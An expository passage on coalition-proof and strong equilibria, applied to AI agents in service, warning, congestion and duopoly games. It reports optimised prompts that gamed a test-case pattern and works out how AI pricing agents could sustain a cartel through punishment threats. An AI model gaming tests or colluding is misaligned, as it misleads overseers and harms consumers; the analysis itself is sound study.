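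Moreno and Wooders prove that the unique equilibrium of a dominance-solvable game is its only coalition-proof profile. They show that a deviation by two or more players is not self-enforcing if it uses any action deleted by iterated elimination of dominated actions. When the earliest of these actions was deleted, every action in the deviation was still in the game, and the player using that action had an alternative that did better against all remaining actions. That player would therefore gain by abandoning the coalition's plan for the alternative, and a single player's deviation is always self-enforcing. A self-enforcing plan can thus use only surviving actions, and in a dominance-solvable game the equilibrium is the only profile made up of them.

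The theorem also holds when players can use correlated strategies, so a shared coin flip or a mediator who sends private recommendations would not make a credible deviation possible.

This matters for the service game of Conitzer and Oesterheld, in which two nearly aligned agents undercut each other from quality 7 down to 0. Each agent's payoff is the lower of the two quality levels, plus 4 if it alone chose that level, 2 if both chose the same level, and nothing if it chose the higher one. An agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 therefore gets 6 + 4 = 10 instead of 7 + 2 = 9.

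For the theorem to apply, the game has to be dominance-solvable, and this takes some checking. Choosing 6 does not strictly dominate choosing 7, because the two give the same payoff whenever the other agent chooses 5 or less. A mixture does, however. Suppose an agent chooses 6 with probability 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 evenly among the levels from 0 to 5. Its expected payoffs, rounded to two decimals, are then higher than those from choosing 7 in every case:

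| Other agent's level | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing 7** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Choosing 6** | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **The mixture** | 9.30 | 7.70 | 5.23 | 4.27 | 3.27 | 2.23 | 1.17 | 0.07 |

Level 7 is therefore eliminated for both agents. The same kind of mixture, with probability 0.8 on the next level down and the rest spread evenly over the levels below that, then eliminates level 6 and each level after it down to 2. Only levels 1 and 0 then remain, and 0 is better than 1 against either of them. Moreno and Wooders' definition of strict dominance allows mixtures, so the theorem applies, and zero quality from both agents is the game's only coalition-proof equilibrium.

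This outcome harms both the agents and the public. The agents are hardly malicious, since their payoffs never differ from q by more than 4, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding more quality levels can bring the alignment as close to perfect as one likes. Letting the agents talk would not help, because if they promised each other to choose 7, either would gain 1 by breaking the promise.

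### Shared signals and missing equilibria

Some games have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders illustrate this with a three-player version of matching pennies, in which the players choose heads or tails at the same time. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two.

The game has three Nash equilibria, and none is coalition-proof. In two of them, players 1 and 2 choose the same face and player 3 chooses the opposite one. Players 1 and 2 lose a penny each, and neither can avoid the loss by switching alone. But if both switch, all three faces match and players 1 and 2 win a penny each. That is the most they can get, so neither has a reason to back out. In the third equilibrium, each player tosses a separate fair coin, all three match a quarter of the time, and players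 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. If they both choose heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and break even, and neither can do better by deviating alone.

A stable agreement exists if players 1 and 2 can secretly toss a shared coin and both choose the face that comes up, while player 3 randomises separately. Everyone then breaks even on average. Players 1 and 2 would lose by failing to match each other, and player 3 cannot predict their coin. No coalition that includes player 3 can benefit all its members, because player 3 wins exactly when the others lose. Moreno and Wooders show that this is the only coalition-proof agreement when correlated strategies are allowed, and that it is immune to every joint deviation, credible or not. Player 3 does worse under this agreement than under separate coin tosses, where player 3 would win one penny on average.

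Allowing shared signals can also make a previously coalition-proof agreement fail. In another of Moreno and Wooders' examples, two firms simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that can support only one. A firm that enters alone gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both enter, each gets −2, and if neither does, each gets 0. In one Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability one half and has an expected payoff of −1/2. This equilibrium is coalition-proof because in the other equilibria one firm enters and the other stays out, which is worse for the firm that stays out.

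Suppose the firms can now announce their intentions once before they choose. The announcements are not binding, but the firms can agree to honour them whenever exactly one says that it will enter, and to go back to tossing coins otherwise. If each announces "enter" with probability 3/4, each has an expected payoff of −5/16, and neither has a reason to depart from the arrangement. The original equilibrium is therefore no longer coalition-proof once the firms can exchange a single round of messages. The definition of Bernheim and colleagues assumes that players can talk but must randomise separately. Moreno and Wooders regard this combination as a defect, since players can coordinate their randomness by talking. For agents that exchange messages before they act, the correlated version is usually more appropriate.

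Whether a coalition will abandon an agreement also depends on when its members can talk. Suppose two agents can each yield or hold firm. Both get 6 if both yield and 0 if both hold firm. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than both holding firm, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each agent its part. Each agent expects 5, and neither gains by disobeying. If the mediator instead picked "both yield" half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time, each agent would expect 5.25 and would still obey. If the agents can talk before the mediator speaks, both will want to switch to these odds. Once the mediator has spoken, an agent told to hold firm will refuse to switch, because it knows it is about to get 7, the highest payoff in the game. Moreno and Wooders let coalitions plan only before the recommendations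 arrive, so the equal-odds agreement fails their test. It passes Einy and Peleg's test, in which coalitions plan after hearing the recommendations.

Even with correlated strategies, a coalition-proof agreement may not exist. Liu and colleagues prove this with a game in which three players divide five coins by voting. Each player votes for a ranking of the three players. If at least two votes agree, the player ranked first in those votes gets three coins, the second gets two and the third gets none. If all three votes differ, nobody gets anything.

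Any agreement that no single player would break can still be broken by the two players with the lowest expected payoffs. There are only five coins, so the poorest player expects fewer than 2 and the next poorest fewer than 3. These two can guarantee themselves 2 and 3 by voting together for a ranking that puts the poorest player second and the other first. This deviation is credible because neither player would gain by abandoning it. The player with 3 already has the maximum. The player with 2 could gain only by siding with the third player's vote, but if that paid more than 2, this player would already have broken the original agreement alone. No agreement is therefore coalition-proof. Moreno and Wooders reach the same conclusion for a game devised by Einy and Peleg, where the player who is doing worst can always find a partner for a credible deviation.

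Every finite two-player game has a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, because at least one of its Nash equilibria is not worse for both players than any other. With three or more players, an operator may find that no equilibrium is coalition-proof, or that the answer depends on which signals the agents can share.

### When the test excludes nothing

In one large and practically important class of games, every Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof, so the refinement cannot separate good equilibria from bad ones.

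The class has two defining features. Under *strategic substitutes*, each player wants to do less of something when the others do more of it. Under *monotone externalities*, an increase in one player's activity either helps all the others or hurts all the others. Voluntary contributions to a public good are an example, because everyone benefits from others' contributions and has less reason to contribute when others give more. Models of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce often fit too, and *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applied the test to such an oligopoly.

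Results on coalition-proofness grew stronger over time. Yi (1999), in *On the coalition-proofness of the Pareto frontier of the set of Nash equilibria*, argued that the efficient members of that set are coalition-proof if, among other conditions, the game has three players or each player is affected by the others only through the sum of their choices. Shinohara (2009), in *Coalition-proof Nash Equilibrium of Aggregative Games*, found that in games of the second type, no coalition can credibly and profitably deviate from any Nash equilibrium. Quartieri and Shinohara (2015), in *Coalition-proofness in a class of games with strategic substitutes*, extended this to a broader class in which players may respond to something other than a simple sum. They showed that every Nash equilibrium without randomisation is coalition-proof, and that none of these equilibria is worse for everyone than another.

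The case of contributions shows why. Suppose some agents leave a Nash equilibrium together, all of them gain, and none wants to change its own part of the new plan. Each was already contributing its best amount given what the others contributed, so it can have gained only if the others now contribute more in total. But under strategic substitutes, an agent wants to contribute no more than before when others contribute more. So no member of the coalition has raised its contribution, and the agents outside have not changed theirs. The others' total therefore cannot have risen for any member, which contradicts the assumption that all of them gained.

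Passing the test says nothing about efficiency here. Suppose three agents share a service, and each can run a security check on it at a cost of 3. One check is worth 4 to every agent, two are worth 6 and three are worth 8:

| Number of agents that run a check | Payoff of each agent that does | Payoff of each agent that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | – |

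The game has three Nash equilibria without randomisation, and in each a different agent does the work alone. That agent would get 0 instead of 1 if it stopped, and either of the others would get 3 instead of 4 if it joined in. All three agents would be better off if they all ran checks, since each would get 5. But any one of them could then get 6 by stopping, so the deviation is not self-enforcing. All three equilibria are coalition-proof even though they are harmful to members. The test also does not help predict which agent will be left with the work.

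Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, examined tests that are stricter than coalition-proof equilibrium but weaker than strong equilibrium. If a deviation counts only when no single member would gain by changing its part of the plan, the test still excludes no Nash equilibria in these games, for the reason just given. A looser condition counts a deviation as long as no member would want to return to its original strategy. This excludes some Nash equilibria in certain games, but none in those that satisfy a slightly stronger form of strategic substitutes. It also counts deviations that members would go on to break in some other way. Shinohara doubts that such deviations are credible, so excluding more equilibria would mean giving up some of the realism that motivated the test.

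### Semi-strong equilibrium and the pirates

A profile is a *semi-strong Nash equilibrium* if no coalition has a deviation that benefits all its members and is a Nash equilibrium among them, with everyone outside the coalition keeping to the original profile. No single member would gain by breaking such a deviation, but it counts even if a smaller group within the coalition would. More deviations therefore count than under the coalition-proof test, so every semi-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof. The semi-strong condition is also simpler to check because it is not recursive.

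The stricter test does not rule out outcomes that harm members either. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, so mutual defection is a semi-strong equilibrium as well as a coalition-proof one.

In *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions*, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024) ask whether a designer can make a chosen agreement resilient to coalitions by giving the players more options. In their example, three pirates divide 300 coins, and each can cooperate or defect. If exactly two defect, they take 150 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each pirate gets 100. Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium, since a pirate who defects alone still gets 100. But two pirates can defect together, and neither would then want to go back to cooperating, so the equilibrium is neither semi-strong nor coalition-proof.

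Now add a third action, "betray". It has an effect only when exactly two pirates fail to cooperate. A pirate who betrays a defector takes all 300 coins, and if both betray, the cooperating pirate gets everything. When the third pirate cooperates, the other two face these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other betrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
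| **Defects** | 100, 100 | 150, 150 | 0, 300 |
| **Betrays** | 100, 100 | 300, 0 | 0, 0 |

The plot to defect together is no longer stable, because each plotter can double their own takings by betraying the other. No other plan that is stable between the two plotters gives both of them more than 100 coins, and all three pirates together cannot improve on an equal split of 300 coins. Cooperation is now semi-strong, although nobody needs to use the new action.

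Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can do this for any Nash equilibrium of any game with bounded payoffs. For an equilibrium without randomisation, the designer only needs to add a "report" action that rewards a player for exposing a deviator and punishes the deviator. Randomised equilibria are harder because an unexpected action may be due to chance, so the construction lets players bet on what the others will do. If the players have no private information, the designer can also ensure that the chosen equilibrium is at least as good for every player as any other Nash equilibrium of the game with the added actions.

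The result is powerful against plots among a few agents, but it protects whichever equilibrium the designer starts with, including a harmful one. The starting point must also be a Nash equilibrium. Adding actions can't make mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, because the old actions and their payoffs remain and an agent can still raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The designer also has to set the payoffs of the new actions. Pirates who betray each other take coins that already existed, but a reward for reporting and a punishment for the agent reported are external incentives if someone other than the agents provides them.

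## Games in which the coalition tests select the better outcome

The tests do much better in games with several Nash equilibria, one of which every agent prefers to the others. Agents can get stuck in a worse equilibrium because none of them gains by changing strategy alone. A coalition can move together to the better one, and because that is also a Nash equilibrium, no member gains by switching back alone.

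### The proof for two players

Suppose a two-player game has Nash equilibria s and t, and t gives both players more than s. Both players gain if they switch together from s to t, so s is not a strong Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain by unilaterally deviating from t, so the switch is self-enforcing and s is not coalition-proof either.

The equilibrium t fails both tests if a third equilibrium is better for both players. It fails the strong test if any other outcome is better for both, even one that is not an equilibrium.

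With three or more players, the strong test still rejects s, because everyone gains by moving to t. The coalition-proof test may not reject s, because two of the players might have a credible plan to deviate from t together, in which case the move from s to t is not self-enforcing.

### A game about paying to warn someone else

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) introduces a game of this kind for language-model agents. Each of two agents must pick an option in its own case. The options' values are visible, but one option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which.

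In the work stage, an agent either answers an easy local question, which earns it 0.35, or gives up 0.10 to learn the unsafe option in its partner's case. If it learns the unsafe option, it can post a warning on a shared board. Both agents then choose an option. An agent earns 0.15 for picking the best safe option in its own case, and each agent earns another 0.50 if both do.

Malenfant calculates the payoffs on the assumption that agents pass on what they learn, heed warnings, and choose wrongly without one:

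| | Agent 2 queries | Agent 2 stays local |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 queries** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent 1 stays local** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to query, because an agent that switched alone would reduce its payoff from 0.55 to 0.50. It is also an equilibrium for both to stay local, because an agent that queried alone would reduce its payoff from 0.35 to −0.10. In a third equilibrium, each agent queries with probability 0.90 and has an expected payoff of 0.485.

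Mutual querying is the only equilibrium that passes the coalition tests. It gives each agent 0.55, the highest payoff in any cell, so no coalition can improve on it, and it is both strong and coalition-proof. The other two equilibria fail both tests because both agents would gain by switching together to mutual querying, and neither would then back out.

This result depends heavily on the cost of a query. At a cost of 0.20, each agent would get 0.45 if both queried, but an agent could get 0.50 by staying local while its partner queried. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only coalition-proof outcome is for both to stay local. Malenfant puts the boundary at 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would be better off if both queried, but neither has a reason to.

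### How sure an agent has to be

Even with a penalty of 0.10, querying is risky. An agent that queries instead of staying local gains 0.05 if its partner also queries and loses 0.45 otherwise. If the partner queries with probability p, the expected gain is 0.05p − 0.45(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.90. An agent that is 85% sure its partner will query should therefore stay local.

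Game theorists call the equilibrium in which both agents query *payoff-dominant*, because it is better for both, and the one in which both stay local *risk-dominant*, because staying local is safer for an agent that does not know what its partner will do. The coalition tests use only the payoffs after everyone has moved, so this uncertainty does not affect their results.

The problem gets worse in larger groups. In Malenfant's version for n agents, each agent can query the case of the next agent in a ring, and the team reward depends on every case being solved. Each agent still receives 0.55 if all query and 0.35 if all stay local, so the strong test has the same result at every group size. But an agent should query only if it is more than 90% sure that all the others will. With ten agents acting independently, this requires each of the other nine to query with a probability above about 98.8%.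 As with the old communication protocol, only the whole group can gain by leaving the bad equilibrium, because the team reward is lost if even one agent stays local.

### What the language models did

Malenfant ran 45 two-agent episodes at these payoffs with each of five large models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. The board opened only after the agents had decided whether to query, so they could not agree beforehand to query.

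| Model | Agents that queried | Episodes with both final choices correct | Agents with valid output at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 78% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 22% | 44% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 20% | 69% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 0% | 49% |

Sol found the better equilibrium without discussion. Opus queried just often enough to leave a partner indifferent between querying and staying local. The figures for the other three are low partly because Malenfant counted unreadable work actions as decisions not to query.

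Thirteen smaller open-weight models did worse, although their averages also include games with other costs, rewards and group sizes. Eleven achieved team success in at most 1.2% of episodes, compared with 11.7% for a program that picked valid actions at random. Gemma-2-2B queried 78% of the time but never succeeded, mostly because the information it got did not lead to a correct final choice.

In a second experiment, Malenfant removed the uncertainty about the partner by scripting it to query every time. The experiment varied the query cost and the model's share of the team reward, and collected 3,015 decisions from each of the five large models. When querying was worth 0.05 more than staying local, the same advantage it has in the table when the partner is certain to query, Sol and Opus always queried and Nemotron queried in 404 of 405 decisions. Nemotron never queried when querying was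 worth 0.05 less than staying local.

Nemotron's 44% in the full game therefore does not come from a general unwillingness to pay for a query. Doubt about the partner may explain part of the gap, but the script also removed the risk of later mistakes, and Malenfant did not measure what the models believed about each other.

Fable, Opus and Sol cooperated more than the theory predicts for players who care only about the stated payoffs. With the scripted partner, Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions in which staying local would have given it a higher payoff, and Opus in 46.3%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In their stated reasons, they sometimes gave priority to protecting the other agent from the unsafe option. In the full game, Sol queried 80% of the time at a cost of 0.25, where the coalition-proof test selects staying local.

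The two best models, Opus and Sol, performed differently in large groups. Opus's query rate fell from 90% with two agents to 61% with four and 15% with ten, and no Opus group of six or more succeeded. Its output remained valid throughout, so formatting errors did not cause the decline. Sol still queried 96% of the time in groups of ten, and 69% of those groups succeeded. If each of an agent's nine partners queries 96% of the time, all nine do so about 69% of the time. This is well below the required 90%, so a Sol agent concerned only with its own payoff should have stayed local.

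### Congestion games

In a *congestion game*, each agent chooses one or more resources, such as servers or roads, and the payoff from using a resource depends only on how many agents use it. *Strong price of anarchy* (Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, 2009) reports that Holzman and Law-Yone (1997) characterised the congestion games that have a strong Nash equilibrium.

When agents travel through a network, whether a strong equilibrium exists depends on the network's shape and on whether sharing raises or lowers costs. *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games* (Holzman and Monderer, 2015) brings these results together. If sharing lowers costs and all agents have the same start and destination, every network has a strong equilibrium. All agents can take the route with the lowest cost when everyone uses it, and no other arrangement would give any agent a lower cost. Everyone using a worse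 route may also be a Nash equilibrium, but the coalition of all agents would switch to the better one.

If sharing raises costs, as in traffic, a strong equilibrium is guaranteed for every choice of costs only on *extension-parallel* networks. These are built from single links by joining networks in parallel or by adding one link at a time in series.

The simplest extension-parallel network is a set of servers from which each agent picks one. Andelman and colleagues prove that a strong equilibrium exists in a related scheduling game, where each agent assigns one job to one machine and wants the total load on that machine to be low. A job's load can differ between machines.

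Each assignment gives a list of the machines' loads, ordered from highest to lowest. The proof uses the assignment with the smallest list, comparing the highest loads first, then the second highest, and so on. If some coalition could move so that all its members gained, there would be a smallest such coalition. The machines its members join must be the same ones they leave. If an agent joined a machine that nobody left, it could have gained by moving alone, and if an agent left a machine that nobody joined, the others could have gained without it. Each of these machines therefore receives an agent that gained by moving, so each machine's new load is below the highest load any of them had before. The new list would then be smaller than the smallest list, which is impossible.

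Liu and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, a computer can find a strong equilibrium of a congestion game in polynomial time, so the hardness results for general games need not apply here.

However, the scheduling proof covers only coalitions whose members don't randomise. Suppose three agents each have one job of equal size to run on two identical machines. Two of them share a machine and face a load of 2. If those two each stay with probability 3/4 and switch with probability 1/4, the expected load for each falls to 1.875. Andelman and colleagues show that with five or more identical machines and more than three times as many equal jobs as machines, no strategy profile is stable against coalitions of up to four agents that can randomise.

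### The strong price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost. Andelman and colleagues define the *strong price of anarchy* the same way, but with the worst strong equilibrium. In their scheduling game, the cost is the load on the busiest machine. Comparing the two ratios shows how much of the loss comes from a lack of coordination.

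Suppose three agents each place one job on a machine, and each job runs best on a different machine. A job creates a load of 0.01 on its best machine and 1 on any other. If each job sits alone on the wrong machine, every agent faces a load of 1. An agent that moved alone to its job's best machine would share it with a misplaced job and face a load of 1.01, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, even though its load is 100 times that of the best arrangement. All three agents can reach the best arrangement by moving together, and it is the only strong equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 100 and the strong price of anarchy is 1.

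For m machines in general, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, because the load of 0.01 could be made arbitrarily small. The strong price of anarchy, however, is at most 2m − 1 for any number of jobs. With three machines, the worst strong equilibrium is therefore at most five times as bad as the optimum. This bound depends on large coalitions being able to coordinate. If only pairs can coordinate in the three-job example, the bad arrangement is still stable and the ratio is again 100.

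The strong price can exceed 1 because a coalition needs the consent of all its members. Suppose job A has a load of 1 on either of two machines, while job B has a load of 1 on the first and 2 on the second. If A is on the first machine and B is on the second, B faces a load of 2. Swapping machines would reduce this to 1, but A would gain nothing, so it has no reason to agree. B would still face a load of 2 if it joined A on the first machine. The arrangement is therefore strong, even though its busiest machine carries twice the optimal load. It does not harm members in the sense used here, because no other outcome is better for both A and B.

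In some games, the stricter test improves the guarantee less or not at all. With identical machines, the price of anarchy is at most 2, and Andelman and colleagues show that the strong price of anarchy is no better in the worst case. They also study a game in which agents buy links to shorten their distances to one another. When a link costs at least 2, the strong price is at most 2, while the ordinary price can reach at least 3. *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games* (2017) shows that the strong price can be as high as 3/2, so some loss remains even when any group can coordinate.

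### What discussion has to supply

The tests identify the outcome that would survive if the agents could discuss their options and move together, but they do not show that agents will reach it. The standard learning algorithms that Liu and colleagues ran on the Stag Hunt settled on the bad equilibrium, even though both players would have left it if they could have moved together.

In the query game, discussion has to take place before the work stage to be useful, and a promise to query may carry little information. An agent that intends to stay local gets 0.50 if its partner queries and 0.35 otherwise, so it also wants to convince its partner that it will query, and it would send the same message as an honest agent.

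Each agent will keep its promise only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will do the same. The discussion has to create that confidence on both sides, and each agent has to believe that the other has it. Even if an agent always means to query, its partner should stay local if the agent produces an unreadable action 15% of the time.

A record of past cooperation, a shared convention, a mediator's recommendation or common instructions could provide the necessary confidence. Malenfant's attempts to improve the models' prompts show how common instructions can go wrong. When an automatic optimiser rewrote Muse's instructions to raise its game score, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but querying fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the test cases, where the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this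 pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

Malenfant then used a method that credits a query only if it improves the result whichever option turns out to be unsafe. With the resulting instructions, Muse queried and succeeded in every episode, with or without the pattern, even though the game's payoffs had not changed. But both agents in the experiment received these instructions. Two companies deploying their own agents would each need good reason to believe that the other's agent had similar instructions.

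## Harm to people outside the coalition

Learning to trust each other helps both agents in the query game and harms no one in the game. It can also help two sellers, but at their customers' expense. Whether stability against coalitions protects the customers depends on whether the sellers can keep an agreement.

### A market with two firms

Two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each firm, or the AI agent that runs it, chooses how many units to produce. The price is 12 minus total output, or zero if output exceeds 12. Economists call a market with two firms a duopoly, and a *Cournot* duopoly if the firms compete by choosing output.

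The buyers are not players. Their *consumer surplus* is the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they actually pay. With this price rule, it equals half the square of total output, for output up to 12 units.

| | Outputs | Price | Profits | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 | 32 |
| Cartel | 3, 3 | 6 | 18, 18 | 18 |
| Firm 1 cheats on the cartel | 4.5, 3 | 4.5 | 20.25, 13.5 | 28.125 |

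Each firm's most profitable output is half of what remains of the 12 units after subtracting the other firm's output. If one firm produces 4, the other's best output is also 4, so competition is a Nash equilibrium. Joint profit, which is total output times price, peaks at 36 when the firms produce 6 units in total. A cartel that splits those 6 units equally earns each firm 2 more than competition does and costs consumers 14. If the firms meet only once, the cartel isn't an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival produces 3 units does best by producing 4.5, which earns it 20.25 instead of 18.

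### When the firms meet once

The one-shot game has no strong Nash equilibrium. The competitive equilibrium is not strong because both firms gain if they cut output to 3 units each. In the only other Nash equilibria, each firm produces 12 units or more, so the price is zero whatever either firm does alone. Both would still gain if they cut output together by enough to raise the price.

Competition is coalition-proof, however. An agreement to cut output to 3 units each is not self-enforcing, since either firm would then produce 4.5, and no other Nash equilibrium is better for both firms. Consumers are therefore protected because the firms cannot keep an agreement. The same failure left the two agents on the shared cluster with 1 each instead of 3. Competition still harms the firms by their own objectives, because each gets 16 when both could have had 18.

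The protection extends beyond two firms. With three, each produces 3 units in equilibrium and earns 9. Two of them could cut back to 2.25 units each and earn 10.125, but either could then earn about 11.4 by raising its output to 3.375. Many output games have strategic substitutes, so all their Nash equilibria are coalition-proof. Shinohara notes that such games may have no strong equilibrium.

### When the firms meet repeatedly

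Most firms compete more than once. Suppose the two play the same game repeatedly, with no known final round, and each sees what the other produced. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value of a unit of profit in the next round relative to one now. It is below 1 because firms may be impatient or the market may not last until the next round.

Consider the following agreement. Each firm produces 3 units until somebody produces something else, and from then on both produce 4 units forever. A firm that keeps to it earns 18 in every round, which is worth 18/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats earns 20.25 once and 16 in every later round. Cheating doesn't pay if

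18/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 18 ≥ 20.25 − 4.25δ, so δ must be at least 2.25/4.25 = 9/17, or about 0.53. Waiting a few rounds before cheating doesn't help, because the firm faces the same choice in each round.

This threshold is easy to meet. If the firms don't care when they are paid, a 53% chance of the market surviving from one round to the next is enough. An agent that sets output daily would normally value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's.

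When the discount factor is at least 9/17, the cartel is a strong Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The only possible coalitions are each firm alone and the pair. Neither firm gains by deviating alone, as calculated above. The pair can't gain either, because the firms already earn the maximum total profit of 36 in every round. Any gain to one firm would be a loss to the other, so the agreement also passes the stricter test, in which a deviation counts if one member gains and none loses. A shared random signal doesn't change this, because no average of joint profits can exceed 36.

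Competition, the better outcome for consumers, is coalition-proof in the one-shot game, but repetition changes this too. Producing 4 units in every round is still a Nash equilibrium, but the cartel is now one as well, and both firms prefer it. A joint move from competition to the cartel is therefore self-enforcing, so competition is no longer coalition-proof.

Less patient firms can still hold a weaker agreement, so some harm to consumers is possible at every δ above zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on implicit cartels, finds the lowest output that the same kind of threat can support for any given δ. For δ below 9/17, that output is (36 − 20δ)/(9 − δ) units per firm in this market. At δ = 0.25, each firm produces about 3.54 units, the price is about 4.91 and consumer surplus falls from 32 to about 25.

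The full cartel is harder to sustain with more firms. For n firms, the formula in those notes simplifies here to a threshold of (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), which is 0.57 for three firms and 0.75 for ten, and approaches 1 as n grows. Slow detection also makes the cartel harder to sustain. If a firm cheats unnoticed for two rounds, it collects 20.25 twice, and the threshold for two firms rises from 0.53 to 0.73.

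Both results agree with the conditions for collusion in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), which reports that collusion is easier when a few parties interact repeatedly and can observe one another, and that it needs internal monitoring and a credible punishment. The calculation shows only that such agreements are possible, and the repeated game has many other equilibria. However, the paper cites simulations in which independent learning algorithms reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

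### Whether the firms would carry out the threat

A cartel held together by a threat lasts only if the firms believe the threat. After one firm cheats, the agreement requires both to abandon the cartel and earn 16 each forever. Both would earn 18 if they resumed the cartel, so they have good reason to do so if they can talk. But a firm that expects to be forgiven will cheat, because it then earns 20.25 now and 18 afterwards, so the threat no longer holds the cartel together.

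Game theorists call this the renegotiation problem. The strong Nash test doesn't detect it, because that test considers deviations from the plan as a whole, and the punishment never starts if everyone follows the plan. Even *subgame perfection*, which requires the firms' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, doesn't detect it, because once competition has begun, the firms gain only if they stop competing together.

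If the objection held generally, consumers would benefit, because agents that can talk to each other would find it harder to collude. It does hold when the firms know which round will be the last. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows this with a game played twice, and the duopoly can be set up the same way. The firms agree to produce 3 units each in the first round and 4 each in the second, but to flood the market with 12 units each in the second round if anyone cheats in the first. A firm that cheats gains 2.25 in the first round and loses 16 in the second, so the threat deters cheating for any δ above about 0.14. Flooding is an equilibrium of the last round, so neither firm would back out of it alone. But after someone cheats, the firms would agree to produce 4 units each and earn 16 each instead of nothing. Both firms can foresee this, so the threat no longer deters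 cheating, and they produce 4 units each from the start.

Ray extends the reasoning to longer games one round at a time. Here the last round always ends in competition, so cheating in the second-to-last round goes unpunished. That makes the second-to-last round competitive too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. For any known number of rounds, competition is the only outcome that survives renegotiation, and consumers keep their surplus of 32.

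Open-ended games are different. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, analysed them independently. Both papers start from the same condition, which Farrell and Maskin call *weak renegotiation-proofness*. An agreement specifies what happens after every history, including histories in which someone cheated. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and never leads to a situation that both players would rather swap for another one the same agreement provides for. The cartel that punishes cheating with permanent competition fails this condition, because after someone cheats, both firms would rather go back to what the agreement specifies when nobody has cheated.

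Farrell and Maskin prove that, when δ is close enough to 1, an agreement can survive if each player can be punished in a way that holds its payoff below the agreed level, even if it resists, and gives the other player at least as much as the agreement did.

The duopoly has such a punishment. After firm 1 cheats, it produces nothing for one round while firm 2 produces 6 units and earns the whole 36. Both then return to 3 units each. If firm 1 refuses to stop producing, the punishment starts again. If firm 2 cheats, the roles are reversed.

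Firm 1 has to prefer accepting its punishment to resisting it. When firm 2 produces 6 units, firm 1's best reply is to produce 3, which brings the price to 3 and earns firm 1 a profit of 9. Resisting therefore gains firm 1 9 now but costs it 18 in the next round, when it would otherwise have been back in the cartel. So firm 1 accepts the punishment if 18δ ≥ 9, or δ ≥ 1/2. Cheating on the cartel doesn't pay then either, since it gains 2.25 and costs 18 one round later. Firm 2 has no reason to forgive, because forgiving would cut its profit in that round from 36 to 18.

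| What follows cheating | Lowest δ at which the cartel holds | Would both firms rather cancel the punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce 4 units forever | 9/17 | Yes |
| Both flood the market for one round | 1/8 | Yes |
| The cheat produces nothing for one round and the other produces 6 units | 1/2 | No |

The second row is a strategy that the MIT OpenCourseWare notes call carrot-and-stick. A firm that refuses to flood the market faces the same punishment in the next round, so neither firm gains by refusing alone, but both would gain by skipping the punishment. The strategy in the third row requires slightly less patience from the firms than permanent competition does, and it doesn't give both firms a reason to skip the punishment. Renegotiation therefore doesn't protect consumers in this market.

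It restricts how unequally the firms can divide the profit. Scaled to this market, Farrell and Maskin's results allow any division of the 36 in which each firm gets more than 4. A firm with a smaller share has little to lose, so keeping it in the agreement would take a punishment that also hurts the other firm. If punishments must also leave joint profit at its maximum, each firm needs more than 9. An equal split gives each firm 18, well above both limits.

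Weak renegotiation-proofness is, as the name suggests, a weak condition. Competing in every round satisfies it, because that agreement provides for only one situation and so offers nothing better to switch to. The two papers strengthen the condition in different ways:

- Farrell and Maskin call an agreement *strongly* renegotiation-proof if no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement is better for both players at any point. Some games have no agreement of this kind.
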